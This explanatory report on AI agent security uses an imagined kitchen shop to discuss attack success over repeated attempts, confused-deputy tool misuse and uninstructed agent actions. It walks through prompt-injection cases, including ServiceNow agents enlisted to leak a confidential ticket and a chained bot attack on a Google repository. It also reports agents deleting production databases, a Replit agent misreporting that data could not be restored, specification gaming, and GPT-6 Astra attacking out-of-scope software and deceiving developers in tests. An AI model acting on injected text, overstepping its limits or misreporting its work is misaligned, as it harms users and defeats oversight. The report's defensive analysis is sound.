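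Most of the shop's tasks may be safer than the formula suggests, but if one of them resembles the weak scenario, an attacker will get through within a few dozen attempts. Testers should therefore report results for each scenario. CAISI recommends this because the consequences also differ between scenarios. An average counts sending a harmless email and running a malicious program as one success each.

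Run-to-run variation also makes it harder to measure whether a defence works. When Anthropic gave another model, Claude Mythos 5, a safeguard that inspects incoming text, the share of coding attacks that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. The safeguard is unlikely to have helped the attacker, so the rise is probably due to chance.

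Adaptive attackers violate independence in the other direction, because they learn from each failure. If pᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the general formula is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success and learns enough from each failure to raise it by one percentage point. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 43%, compared with about 10% for someone who sends the same text ten times. The rise from 11% to 81% in CAISI's first experiment came from this kind of learning, since the attackers had practised on similar tasks.

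A defender can lower an attacker's chances by limiting repeated attempts. If the shop blocks an account after three suspicious tickets, most attackers will never make a hundredth attempt. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Detection and blocking limit attacks through the shop's own ticket form, but attackers can still practise on the same model elsewhere.

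### Consistency across repeated runs

Researchers who evaluate agents have started to report two figures that are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in k runs, while pass^k is the share it completes in all k runs. With five runs, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task would score over 99.9% on pass@k but only 59% on pass^k.

An attacker needs to succeed only once, so a defender should care about the share of scenarios in which the agent resists every attempt. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also measures whether agents succeed on every attempt at ordinary tasks, and divides the tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never completes.

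The broadest measurements of consistency come from Rabanser and colleagues. One of their two benchmarks simulates customer service, with agents that change bookings and issue refunds, and the other requires web browsing and work with files. They ran each task five times at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Providers of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so those models ran with their default settings. The researchers scored each task by the share of successful runs, p:

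outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A high score can mean that the agent fails consistently, so readers need to consider accuracy as well.

Consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest models did not reliably improve on it in both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. The agents were fairly consistent in which actions they took, but less consistent in the order in which they took them. In the shop, the assistant might sometimes issue the refund before looking up the order. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer service tests, though violations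 were much rarer in recent models.

The study's customer service benchmark contained only 26 tasks after the researchers removed those with known errors, and the newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes later models. It ran 13 agents three times each on analytical tasks, grouped by whether the agent should go ahead, change course or stop. GPT-6 Astra was steady on the tasks where it should stop, and every one it completed once, it completed in all three runs. Claude Sonnet 5 was also steadier on these tasks than on those where it should go ahead, while GLM-5.3-Flash was the reverse. When the right decision was to change course, 11 of the 13 agents got no task right in all three runs, mostly because they repeated the same failures. Those agents would fail in much the same way even if their providers made them fully deterministic.

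Three or five runs are enough to find behaviour that varies often, but not the rare failures that matter most for security. If an agent leaks data in 1% of runs, five runs have about a 5% chance of including a leak. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends doing more runs where mistakes would be serious and setting the minimum acceptable results before testing starts. Setting the minimum first stops a company from lowering its standards after seeing the scores.

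Developers have been slow to publish attack success rates over repeated attempts. A VentureBeat comparison this spring found that Anthropic reported how success rose with repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's September system card for GPT-6 Astra included results for 15 attempts.

### Flaky tests and randomised algorithms

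When a flaky test fails, software engineers often run it again and accept a pass. This can be reasonable when the cause is outside the program, such as a slow network. But if the shop did this with a test in which the assistant emailed one customer's address to another, it would discard the only evidence of a real failure. A better method, used in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), is to run each task five times and exclude only runs in which the test equipment failed, for example because the isolated test environment crashed. If the remaining results don't all fall in the same band (pass, partial success or failure), the paper marks the task as varied.

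Randomised algorithms also vary from run to run, yet engineers rely on them even where security is at stake. Some use randomness only to save time. A sorting program that makes random choices may take longer on one run than another, but it always puts the list in the right order. Others can give a wrong answer. The Miller–Rabin test, which cryptographic software uses to find large prime numbers, can mistake a composite number for a prime. A composite number passes each round of the test with a probability of at most one in four, and the rounds are independent, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a trillion.

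So a program that behaves randomly can still be secure. Mathematicians have proved that the limit of one in four holds for every composite number, including any that an attacker picks, and the attacker can't predict the random choices. Nobody has a comparable limit for a language model, whose failure rate depends on text that the attacker writes.

Repetition also reduces errors less dependably for the assistant than for Miller–Rabin, where each extra round makes an error less likely, whatever number is being tested. Suppose the shop ran its assistant three times on every ticket, independently, and followed the majority. An attack that succeeds in 20% of single runs would then succeed only about 10% of the time, but one that succeeds in 90% of single runs would succeed about 97% of the time. Voting would protect the shop from occasional mistakes and weak attacks, but it would make the strongest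 attacks more reliable.

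## Tools used on an attacker's behalf

David C tells developers who give a model tools to plan for the worst an attacker could do by using those tools directly. The courier's dishonest employee, for example, has no account in the shop's refund system, but the assistant does, and his text can lead it to use that account for him. Security engineers described this problem, called the confused deputy, decades before language models existed. They also found a remedy, but it works less well for agents.

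### A compiler that overwrote the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so engineers gave it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned the billing file's name and entered it as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the output overwrote the billing records.

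Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when someone added the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, but could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. The engineers first added a command for choosing between the two, so that a request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some authorities did not concern files.

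Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for a file he could write to himself, instead of typing a file name. He had no capability for the billing file, so he couldn't have passed one on. Because each request includes the authority to carry it out, the compiler never has to determine whose authority applies.

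*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a similar definition for agents. If R is the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource, an agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for which:

(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

Suppose an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up with its own account. The company can prevent this by running the query with the employee's permissions. That fix is less useful against an indirect injection, where the malicious instructions come from a document the agent reads, because the user may have every right to the resource even though the document's author does not.

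Capabilities are also harder to apply to an agent. In the compiler, one line of code writes the statistics and another writes the debugging output, so a programmer can attach the right capability to each. The shop's assistant has no such lines, because the model chooses a tool and its arguments while the program runs, using a context that combines the developer's instructions, the customer's ticket and the courier's report. Even if the program supplied a separate capability for each party, the model would choose which to use, and the attacker's text could influence that choice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found no framework that enforces capabilities all the way from the user to the tool.

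### A refund that passes every check

Suppose the courier's employee has bought a kettle himself (order 5120) and wants a refund without returning it. He hides text in the damage report saying that the same accident broke both kettles, so the assistant should refund both orders. The model outputs a request to refund £39 on order 5120, and the shop's program processes it.

| Step | Question | Answer for order 5120 |
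|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Is this a well-formed request for a tool that exists? | Yes, the refund tool |
| Input validation | Is the order real, and is the amount within its price and the £50 cap? | Yes |
| Authentication | Does the request come from the assistant's account? | Yes, with a valid access token |
| Authorisation | May this account issue refunds? | Yes, on any order |
| Execution | – | The employee receives £39 |

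Every answer is correct, but no step checks whether this ticket is a reason to refund that order. Surapani and colleagues note that ordinary permissions don't cover such questions. A permission to send email, for instance, doesn't specify the task, the recipient or what the message may contain. The shop could stop this refund by adding a rule that the order must belong to the customer who wrote the ticket. But a developer has to think of and write a suitable rule for each tool.

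*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether common toolkits for building agents provide such checks. The "gates" limit which tools an agent can call and are unrelated to Hardy's capabilities. LangChain, LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe all had these gates, but by default none checked whether the values in a particular call, such as the amount or the receiving account, were authorised. In a test with a simulated merchant, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a model output that would change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain's standard code made the change. A small program that compared the account with the merchant's list of approved accounts blocked the same call.

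Conventional payment libraries also send whatever amount the calling program supplies, so this default is not obviously a flaw in the toolkits. Mellafe Zuvic does not report it as a vulnerability. In an agent, though, the amount comes from a model that has just read a stranger's text, rather than from code that a reviewer can check.

Models vary widely in how often they request such calls. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with injections that presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action 18.9% of the time on average, and the 12 cheaper models 60.3%. GPT-4o-mini attempted it every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. In a separate comparison, Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of cases when the injection was a blunt demand, and in 45.9% when it made the action seem necessary for the task.

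These are attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts. One researcher wrote all the scenarios, and the comparison between the cheaper models and the flagships has no confidence interval. If the pattern holds more widely, it is a problem for a shop that handles thousands of tickets a day, because such a shop has good reason to choose a cheap model.

### Too many functions, permissions or decisions

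OWASP calls giving a model more power than it should have "excessive agency". Infosecurity Magazine reports that this risk rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list. In OWASP's announcement of the list (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk for which expert judgement most clearly matches the incident record.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* divides the problem into three kinds of excess, each of which the shop could remove with a different change.

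| Kind of excess | What it means | In the shop's assistant | Change that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | A tool can do things that the job doesn't require | The email tool can also search and forward the shop's inbox | Use a tool that can only reply to the current ticket |
| Permissions | The account behind a tool can reach more than the job requires | The database account can read and change every customer's record | Use a read-only account limited to the customer who wrote the ticket |
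| Autonomy | An important action happens without independent approval | The program pays every refund as soon as the model requests it | Have a member of staff approve each refund |

The same harm can have several of these causes. In OWASP's example, a personal assistant that only needs to summarise incoming mail uses a tool that can also send mail, and a malicious email makes the assistant forward private messages to the attacker. The developer could choose a tool without a send function, give the assistant read-only access to the mail service, or require the user to press "send" on every draft.

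An agent's excess permissions also add to the damage from attacks that begin conventionally. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* describes a built-in agent that could create records in any table of a company's database. An attacker who had impersonated an administrator could have used the agent to create a new administrator account. The attack would not have needed prompt injection, but an agent restricted to a few tables could not have created that account.

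Approval is the weakest of the three changes, because it depends on what the approver sees and how closely they look. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend that a request for approval state what the action will actually do, including an email's recipients and attachment, instead of only asking whether to continue. Even a precise request to refund £39 on order 5120 for damage in transit would look ordinary to the shop's staff. Surapani and colleagues therefore want approvers to see which sources influenced the action, here the courier's report. They also warn that people who receive too many requests start to approve them mechanically.

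### Three permitted calls and one leak

Tool calls that are harmless individually can cause harm in combination. Suppose Ben wants to find out where his former partner Anna now lives and knows she shops at the same kitchen shop. He writes a ticket claiming that he received her parcel by mistake and needs her details to send it on. The assistant reads the ticket, looks up Anna's record and emails her address to Ben. The shop allows the assistant to read tickets, look up customers and reply to people who have written in.

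A rule that checks one call at a time can't prevent this without blocking honest customers. When Anna writes in, the assistant needs to call lookup(Anna) and email(Anna). When Ben writes in about his own order, it needs to call lookup(Ben) and email(Ben). A rule based only on the tool and the person named in the call must therefore permit all four calls, so it also permits lookup(Anna) followed by email(Ben).

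A rule needs more information to catch the leak. It could search each email for other customers' addresses, but it might miss a paraphrase. It could allow lookups only of the ticket author's own record, which would work unless the assistant sometimes has a good reason to check someone else's, such as when a customer asks about a gift. It could also track information between calls and block any message to Ben that contains anything from Anna's record. Surapani and colleagues recommend considering the whole sequence of calls, but tracking information through a model is difficult because the model mixes its inputs.

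*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves mathematically that narrower permissions are useful but limited. They can stop an agent from sending data to an unauthorised outside destination. But a monitor that checks neither the content nor the quantity of what an agent sends can't prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders, such as Ben's inbox.

An agent can also produce sensitive information by combining sources, even before it sends anything. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a personal assistant with access to a calendar, location data, emails and contacts might infer a relationship that none of these sources reveals alone. Database engineers have long known a version of this problem, in which several permitted statistical queries together expose one person's record. Their defences, such as adding random noise to the answers, don't transfer easily to agents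 that combine text from many tools.

### A ServiceNow ticket that enlisted a second agent

Companies use ServiceNow to manage IT support tickets and other internal records, and its Now Assist feature adds AI agents. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed how someone with very limited access could use these agents to read a confidential ticket.

Costello set up two agents supplied by ServiceNow in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He also created a user who could write tickets but not read anyone else's. As this user, he wrote a ticket instructing any agent that read it to copy the description of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket before continuing, and to find another agent that could help if necessary.

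When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, that agent enlisted the second, which read the confidential ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket, which the attacker could open. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give an attacker the administrator role and to email records out of the company.

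The agents ran with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, which is normally the recommended way to avoid a confused deputy. The ordinary access rules also worked, since the low-privileged user couldn't open the confidential ticket directly. But the administrator who started the conversation could open it, so the agents' requests passed the permission check. The administrator had only asked the agents to categorise the low-privileged user's text, but they used the administrator's authority to carry out the instructions in it.

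ServiceNow told Costello that the agents had behaved as intended, and it clarified its documentation. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) reported that, by default, agents were on the same team and visible to one another. Costello advises companies to put agents with different jobs on separate teams and to require approval before privileged tools run. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it has an interest in the problem, but the account is detailed enough for others to check. The account describes a demonstration, not an attack on a customer, and gives no success rate.

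### When one agent trusts another

Several agents with limited powers can be vulnerable to the same attack as one powerful agent, though a developer might expect them to be safer. The shop could have one agent that summarises tickets but can't issue refunds, and a second that issues refunds but sees only the summaries. If the courier's hidden text makes the first agent write "The customer is owed refunds on orders 4417 and 5120", the second agent receives the attacker's claim as a trusted instruction.

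A handover between agents can also drop the user's restrictions. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a hidden request for a payment, which the agent passes to a second agent that handles finance. The first agent doesn't mention that the user asked only for a summary, so the finance agent makes the payment with its own valid credentials. The payment service can confirm which agent is calling, but not that the request began in a stranger's email. Signing the messages between the agents wouldn't help, because the first agent did send the request.

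This kind of trust also left a public Google code repository open to attack. The repository holds the Agent Development Kit, which other developers use to build agents. In August, Lisichkin (2026) reported in *I'll Just Call You* that one of the agents working on the repository could be used to attack another. According to the security company Aviatrix, anyone could post a public issue (a bug report or request) that manipulated an agent that sorted issues. That agent could then trigger a second one that was authorized to fix code. The check on who could start the second agent accepted the request because it came from the trusted account "adk-bot". An attacker might have been able to run their own code and steal credentials. Google removed three of the repository's agent workflows.

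Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent being used to attack another in a real production environment. Costello's demonstration was earlier but used a test set-up, so the claim depends on whether test set-ups count. There are few public examples. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced OWASP's agentic list, they named a real incident for six of the ten entries, but none for insecure communication between agents.

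*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work published mainly from 2022 to 2025, describes the study of risks between agents as "largely exploratory". Some benchmarks now measure how private data leaks from one agent to another. *DelegateGuard* cites one, OMNI-LEAK, in which data leaked even with access controls in place. The evidence shows that misplaced trust between agents can defeat a permission check, but gives little indication of how often this happens.

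### Whether this is only over-privilege

Some security engineers see these cases as the familiar mistake of giving a program more authority than it needs. The security vendor LUPID makes this argument in *Trust Issues was a privilege bug, not a prompt bug* (2026), about a flaw in another Google repository, which holds the coding agent Gemini CLI. Lisichkin (2026), in *My Agentic Trust Issues*, reported that any outsider could have used a single public issue to compromise the project's supply chain, the route by which its code reaches users. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, and Google released emergency fixes in April.

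The argument explains the published cases well. An automated process that reads strangers' bug reports rarely needs authority over the code that users install. In ServiceNow, separate teams would have kept the ticket-reading agent away from the one that could change records. The argument also applies to most of the kitchen shop's problems. The shop's program could identify the customer from their login before running the model, and restrict every tool to that customer's record, orders and email address. Ben could then obtain only his own address, and the courier's employee couldn't get a refund on order 5120. At worst, a customer could talk the assistant into an undeserved refund on their own order, up to the £50 cap.

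But some tasks need private data, outside content and a way to send messages together. Suppose a purchasing manager tells an email assistant to answer a supplier's questions using the project files. The files contain the quantity and delivery date, which the supplier needs, and the highest price the company would pay, which the supplier mustn't learn. The supplier's email contains a hidden request for that price. The assistant has to read the email, open the files and reply to do its job. The supplier is also the correct recipient, so a list of approved addresses wouldn't stop the assistant from revealing the price.

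The company could protect the price during this task by moving it to a file that the assistant can't open. But the manager may next ask whether the supplier's quote is within budget, and the assistant would need the price to answer. Someone would have to decide in advance which facts each task requires and who may receive them. People seldom specify this when they give instructions. Surapani and colleagues observe that a user who asks a model to "triage these tickets" gives it a goal and leaves it to work out the steps, so a program has no precise list of permitted actions to enforce.

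Whether the supplier's attack counts as over-privilege therefore depends on how finely one defines a privilege. If a privilege specifies which fact may go to which person and for what purpose, then the assistant had too much privilege. But by that definition so does any program that someone misuses, and a developer can no longer use the diagnosis to decide what to change. Companies normally define permissions by tool, account and record, so the email assistant could have exactly the permissions its work requires and still tell the supplier the price.

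## Harmful actions with no attacker

Suppose the kitchen shop has a second agent, which keeps the product database consistent with the warehouse's stock list. One night the two differ on 600 products, and the agent deletes them from the database to make the two match. Its context contained no text from a stranger, and nobody at the shop had asked for a deletion. The shop has no attacker to block, and if the agent's account had permission to delete products, there may be no coding error to correct either.

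### A definition from three US agencies

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order now requires US agencies to use the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov.

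The document uses "control incident" to mean a significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises limits set by its operator. These limits can be "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures", according to National Law Review, and must be meant to define the agent's task or keep the agent under human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. When the courier's hidden text gets the shop's assistant to issue a refund, the assistant is following an instruction from the wrong person, so this is not a control incident. Harm from a deliberately planted backdoor doesn't count either.

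An uninstructed action is not always a control incident. If the stock agent spent the whole month's budget on kettles without being told to, it might still not have broken any limit the shop had set. The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and misuse of physical machinery. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

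The practices are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA particularly had in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. A company that uses a finished product can use the same definition, but it will encounter borderline cases.

### Where the line is hard to draw

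Instructions are often vague. A manager who wants duplicate customer records merged might tell an agent to "clean up the customer database", and the agent might delete the records of everyone who hasn't ordered for two years. The definition requires an uninstructed action to be significant and to break a limit. It therefore leaves out routine steps the instruction didn't name, such as looking up a record, but can still include actions the agent took in pursuit of the instruction. Deleting thousands of records meets both conditions, since most companies have at least an implicit rule against destroying customer data without asking. Reasonable managers could disagree about whether moving the old records to an archive does too.

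Error messages can also prompt an agent to take dangerous actions. Suppose a backup program stops with the message "Disk full. Delete old backups to continue", and the agent deletes a shop's only usable backups. The programmer who wrote the message was not an adversary, so the deletion counts as uninstructed. If an attacker had planted the same message in a log file, it would be a prompt injection, even though the agent would have run the same command.

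A similar incident happened at PocketOS, which provides software for automotive businesses, in May 2026. An agent doing a routine task found mismatched credentials and responded by deleting the company's production database (the live one customers depend on) and its backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports the chief executive's explanation that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

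Investigators may not know at first whether an attacker was involved in a harmful action. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises this criticism of the distinction from an expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. During an incident, investigators usually don't know the agent's intent. They have only the account it used, that account's permissions and a log of its actions. They would need the agent's full context to find out whether an attacker had written any of it. The distinction is therefore more useful for working out the cause afterwards than for deciding what to shut down first.

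An agent may also be able to complete a task only by breaking an unstated rule. Suppose the shop tells an agent to find a supplier's delivery date by morning, and the only way is to log in to the supplier's website with a password from an old email. The shop never prohibited this, but most employees would know not to do it. The definition covers the login because it includes implicit policies. Its weakness is that somebody must decide afterwards which policies were implicit, and an operator who forgot to state a rule has a reason to call it obvious.

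The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem in July 2026, when it gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks. The instructions listed the networks to attack and put several other systems off limits, but included no rule on how the agents could use the live internet connection, which AISI had provided partly for downloading tools. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of the 122 runs, and that investigators found no resulting harm. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved, reports that AISI considers the missing rule a possible contributing cause. The agents broke their operator's intended limit, so the definition covers the event, but the instructions were partly at fault.

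### Harm to people outside the arrangement

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, about half of which reached an outside party. These figures come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. He objects that NIST's October document addresses the laboratories, although none of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. The victim experiences an ordinary intrusion and has to respond the same way whether the agent acted by itself or followed a prompt injection.

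The document tells laboratories to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised and to share timelines with them. But whether an event is a control incident depends only on the operator's limits, not on harm to outsiders. If the shop set no limit on how often an agent could check a competitor's prices, and the agent sent so many requests that the competitor's website went down, the shop might find that the agent had broken none of its rules. Mitiga sells security services to the kind of company its co-founder wants the guidance to cover, but the criticism is sound, at least where an operator's rules are lax.

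### One deletion, three possible causes

The log of the shop's stock agent would show that it deleted 600 products, but not why. The agent may have had a mistaken belief about its environment, such as that the products were leftover test entries. An agent can be said to believe something if its actions would make sense if that thing were true.

Alternatively, the goal may have been ambiguous. An instruction to "make the two lists agree" can mean correcting whichever list is wrong, or treating the warehouse's list as correct and deleting everything that isn't on it. An agent could know what the 600 products were and still choose the second meaning.

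The agent may also have met its measured goal while defeating the purpose of that goal, which researchers call specification gaming. Suppose the shop judges the agent by how many mismatches remain in the morning, and that 550 of the 600 products are real ones missing from the warehouse's list, while the other 50 have been discontinued.

| What the agent does | Mismatches reported | Effect on the shop |
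|---|---|---|
| Checks each product and corrects whichever list is wrong | 0 | Both lists are accurate |
| Deletes all 600 from the database | 0 | 550 real products disappear from sale |
| Switches off the nightly comparison | 0 | Nobody notices this error or later ones |

All three actions get a perfect score, and the harmful ones take less work.

The shop's engineers could try to separate the causes by rerunning the task on a copy of the data, changing one thing at a time. If the deletions stop when they label the products as real, the cause was probably a mistaken belief. If a more precise instruction stops them, the goal was ambiguous. If they stop only when the score also counts lost products, the agent was gaming the score. Agents vary from run to run, so each version would need many runs. The causes can also occur together.

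### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent then ran a command that deleted the contents of his live database.

In replies that Lemkin posted publicly, the agent wrote that it had ignored the freeze and had "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state, but he recovered the data that way.

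The empty results may have led the agent to believe that the database was already empty or broken, in which case a command that rebuilt it would have seemed to destroy nothing. But the evidence for this is weak because it comes mainly from the agent. A model's explanation of its conduct is predicted text like the rest of its output, and "panicked" is how a person might describe such a mistake. Eurasia Review makes the general point that a fluent explanation is no substitute for tool logs and access records. The agent's false statement about the rollback shows how unreliable its reports were, and Lemkin could have lost his data if he had believed it.

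Ambiguity explains less of this case. The agent's general task was to build a working application, and the freeze didn't make clear whether repairing something that looked broken counted as a change. But Lemkin had required his permission for any change, so the agent should have asked him first.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent's mistake during development would damage only a test copy. It also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Both measures limit the damage an agent can do if it ignores a freeze, though neither makes it more likely to obey one.

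### Specification gaming as a security failure

A poor measure becomes a security problem when a security control makes a good score harder to reach. The six cyber security agencies give the example of an agent that switches off updates to keep a system running. The stock agent that disables the nightly comparison is another example. Similarly, a coding agent told to get rid of a scanner's warnings could fix the flaws or set the scanner to ignore them.

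NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* names specification gaming as a security risk. Training can encourage it, because developers reward a model for results that a program can measure. According to Lebanon24, OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour behind one of the summer's incidents to training that had rewarded it. Better instructions may not be enough to prevent such behaviour, because the tendency is in the model's weights.

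### An employee's error and a script's bug

Companies lost databases long before they had agents. A tired employee may type a deletion command into the wrong window. A script meant to delete everything in a named folder may delete far more if the name is blank.

The script's bug is the easiest of these errors to fix, because someone can correct the line that should have checked for a blank name. The employee's error has no such line to correct, but the employee knows many unwritten rules, usually hesitates before doing something irreversible, and can explain afterwards what they were thinking, though not always accurately.

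An agent has some of the disadvantages of both. Like the employee, it chooses its action at the time, so a review of its code would not have revealed the deletion. It can also act in seconds and without hesitation, like the script. And it may have no stake in the outcome, in which case the threat of being fired can't make it careful.

Companies already limit the damage from employees' errors by restricting who can change live data, requiring a second person to approve deletions and keeping backups that the same account can't erase. These established methods work whatever the cause of the error, and they would probably have prevented most of the harm at both Replit and PocketOS. In both cases, people had given an agent access that many companies would not give a new employee.

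### How often agents leave their task

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in a simulation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on the supply chain of software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, for example, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The agents could not reach any live system, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks of this kind.

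The two percentages would fit 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If the sample was that small, GPT-5.5's result of zero would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. Completing an attack also takes skill, so a weaker model may be equally inclined to try but fail. However, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate than the other two models.

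AISI then rewrote the instructions to explicitly limit the scope to the listed, local parts of the environment. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet, so unclear instructions can't fully explain the behaviour. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Such a reply arguably gives the agent some discretion, but hardly permission to attack software that the instructions exclude.

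Astra may also have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. AISI considers this possibility the main limitation of its results. A model that recognises a simulation may attack because nothing real is at stake. The simulated rate would then overstate the rate in real use, but the same model could do real damage if it mistook a live system for a simulation.

OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In realistic browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely to lose data or make unauthorised transactions. The company was assessing its own product, and it acknowledges that awareness of being tested limits its results too. Both sets of findings could still be right. Ordinary office work seldom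 gives an agent a reason to attack anyone, so a model can improve on common tasks and still get worse on a rare, dangerous one.

Rates also depend on which runs people count. AISI's July exercise had unauthorised real-world actions in 8% of runs, with some safeguards disabled. Lebanon24 reports that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. In many of those evaluations, leaving the task would presumably have been difficult or pointless, and the count omits any incidents the laboratory failed to notice. None of these figures gives the failure rate of an agent in a shop. A Cloud Security Alliance survey comes closer to everyday use. According to IT Brew, 65% of companies in it reported at least one harmful incident involving an agent, but that figure doesn't distinguish agents' own errors from attacks or show how many tasks they completed safely.

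### Threat models that begin with an adversary

A threat model usually starts with someone who wants to do harm. For the shop's refund tool, a security team might list a dishonest customer, the ticket form as the way in and a fraudulent refund as the aim, then choose a safeguard. The stock agent's deletion would not appear on this list, because no one wanted it or had to break in to cause it.

The team could add the agent itself to the list of adversaries. The October document, as quoted by National Law Review, comes close to this when it tells operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The team would then treat the agent as an untrusted insider, restricting its permissions and storing its logs where it can't access them.

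This still leaves gaps, because security teams rank threats partly by what an attacker would gain. A thief would want the shop's customer list but would gain nothing by deleting 600 products, so the team would protect the list first. But an agent could delete the products without any motive, because of a misunderstanding or a badly chosen score.

Safety engineers can avoid this problem by starting with the outcome. They would list "real products disappear from sale" as a hazard, then look for every way it could happen, including an attack, an employee's mistake or an agent misreading its task. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering dividing its incident guidance into one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

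## Components whose behaviour cannot be read from their files

The kitchen shop's stock agent would have left much the same log if someone had built the deletion of 600 products into its model before the shop installed it. Reviewers can look for hidden behaviour in conventional software by reading its source code, but they can't read a model's weights that way.

### Rebuilding a library and retraining a model

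Suppose the shop downloads a library that calculates postage. A developer can open its source code and find the line that adds a surcharge for parcels over two kilograms. A developer who distrusts the ready-made file can build a new one from the source and compare the two. The shop also downloads an open-weight model, whose weights are numbers such as 0.0132 and −0.847. What the model has learned about refunds depends on a great many of these numbers, which also affect its answers on other subjects.

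Rebuilding the library is equivalent to retraining the model from scratch. Few suppliers publish everything this requires, and it takes a lot of computing power. Even an exact copy would prove only that the weights came from a particular set of training data. If that data contained something malicious, the retrained model would learn it too. A reviewer can read the source code of a rebuilt library, but the training data is too large to read in full. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 13 billion weights should be trained on 260 billion tokens, which would take one person about 1,500 years to read without a break.

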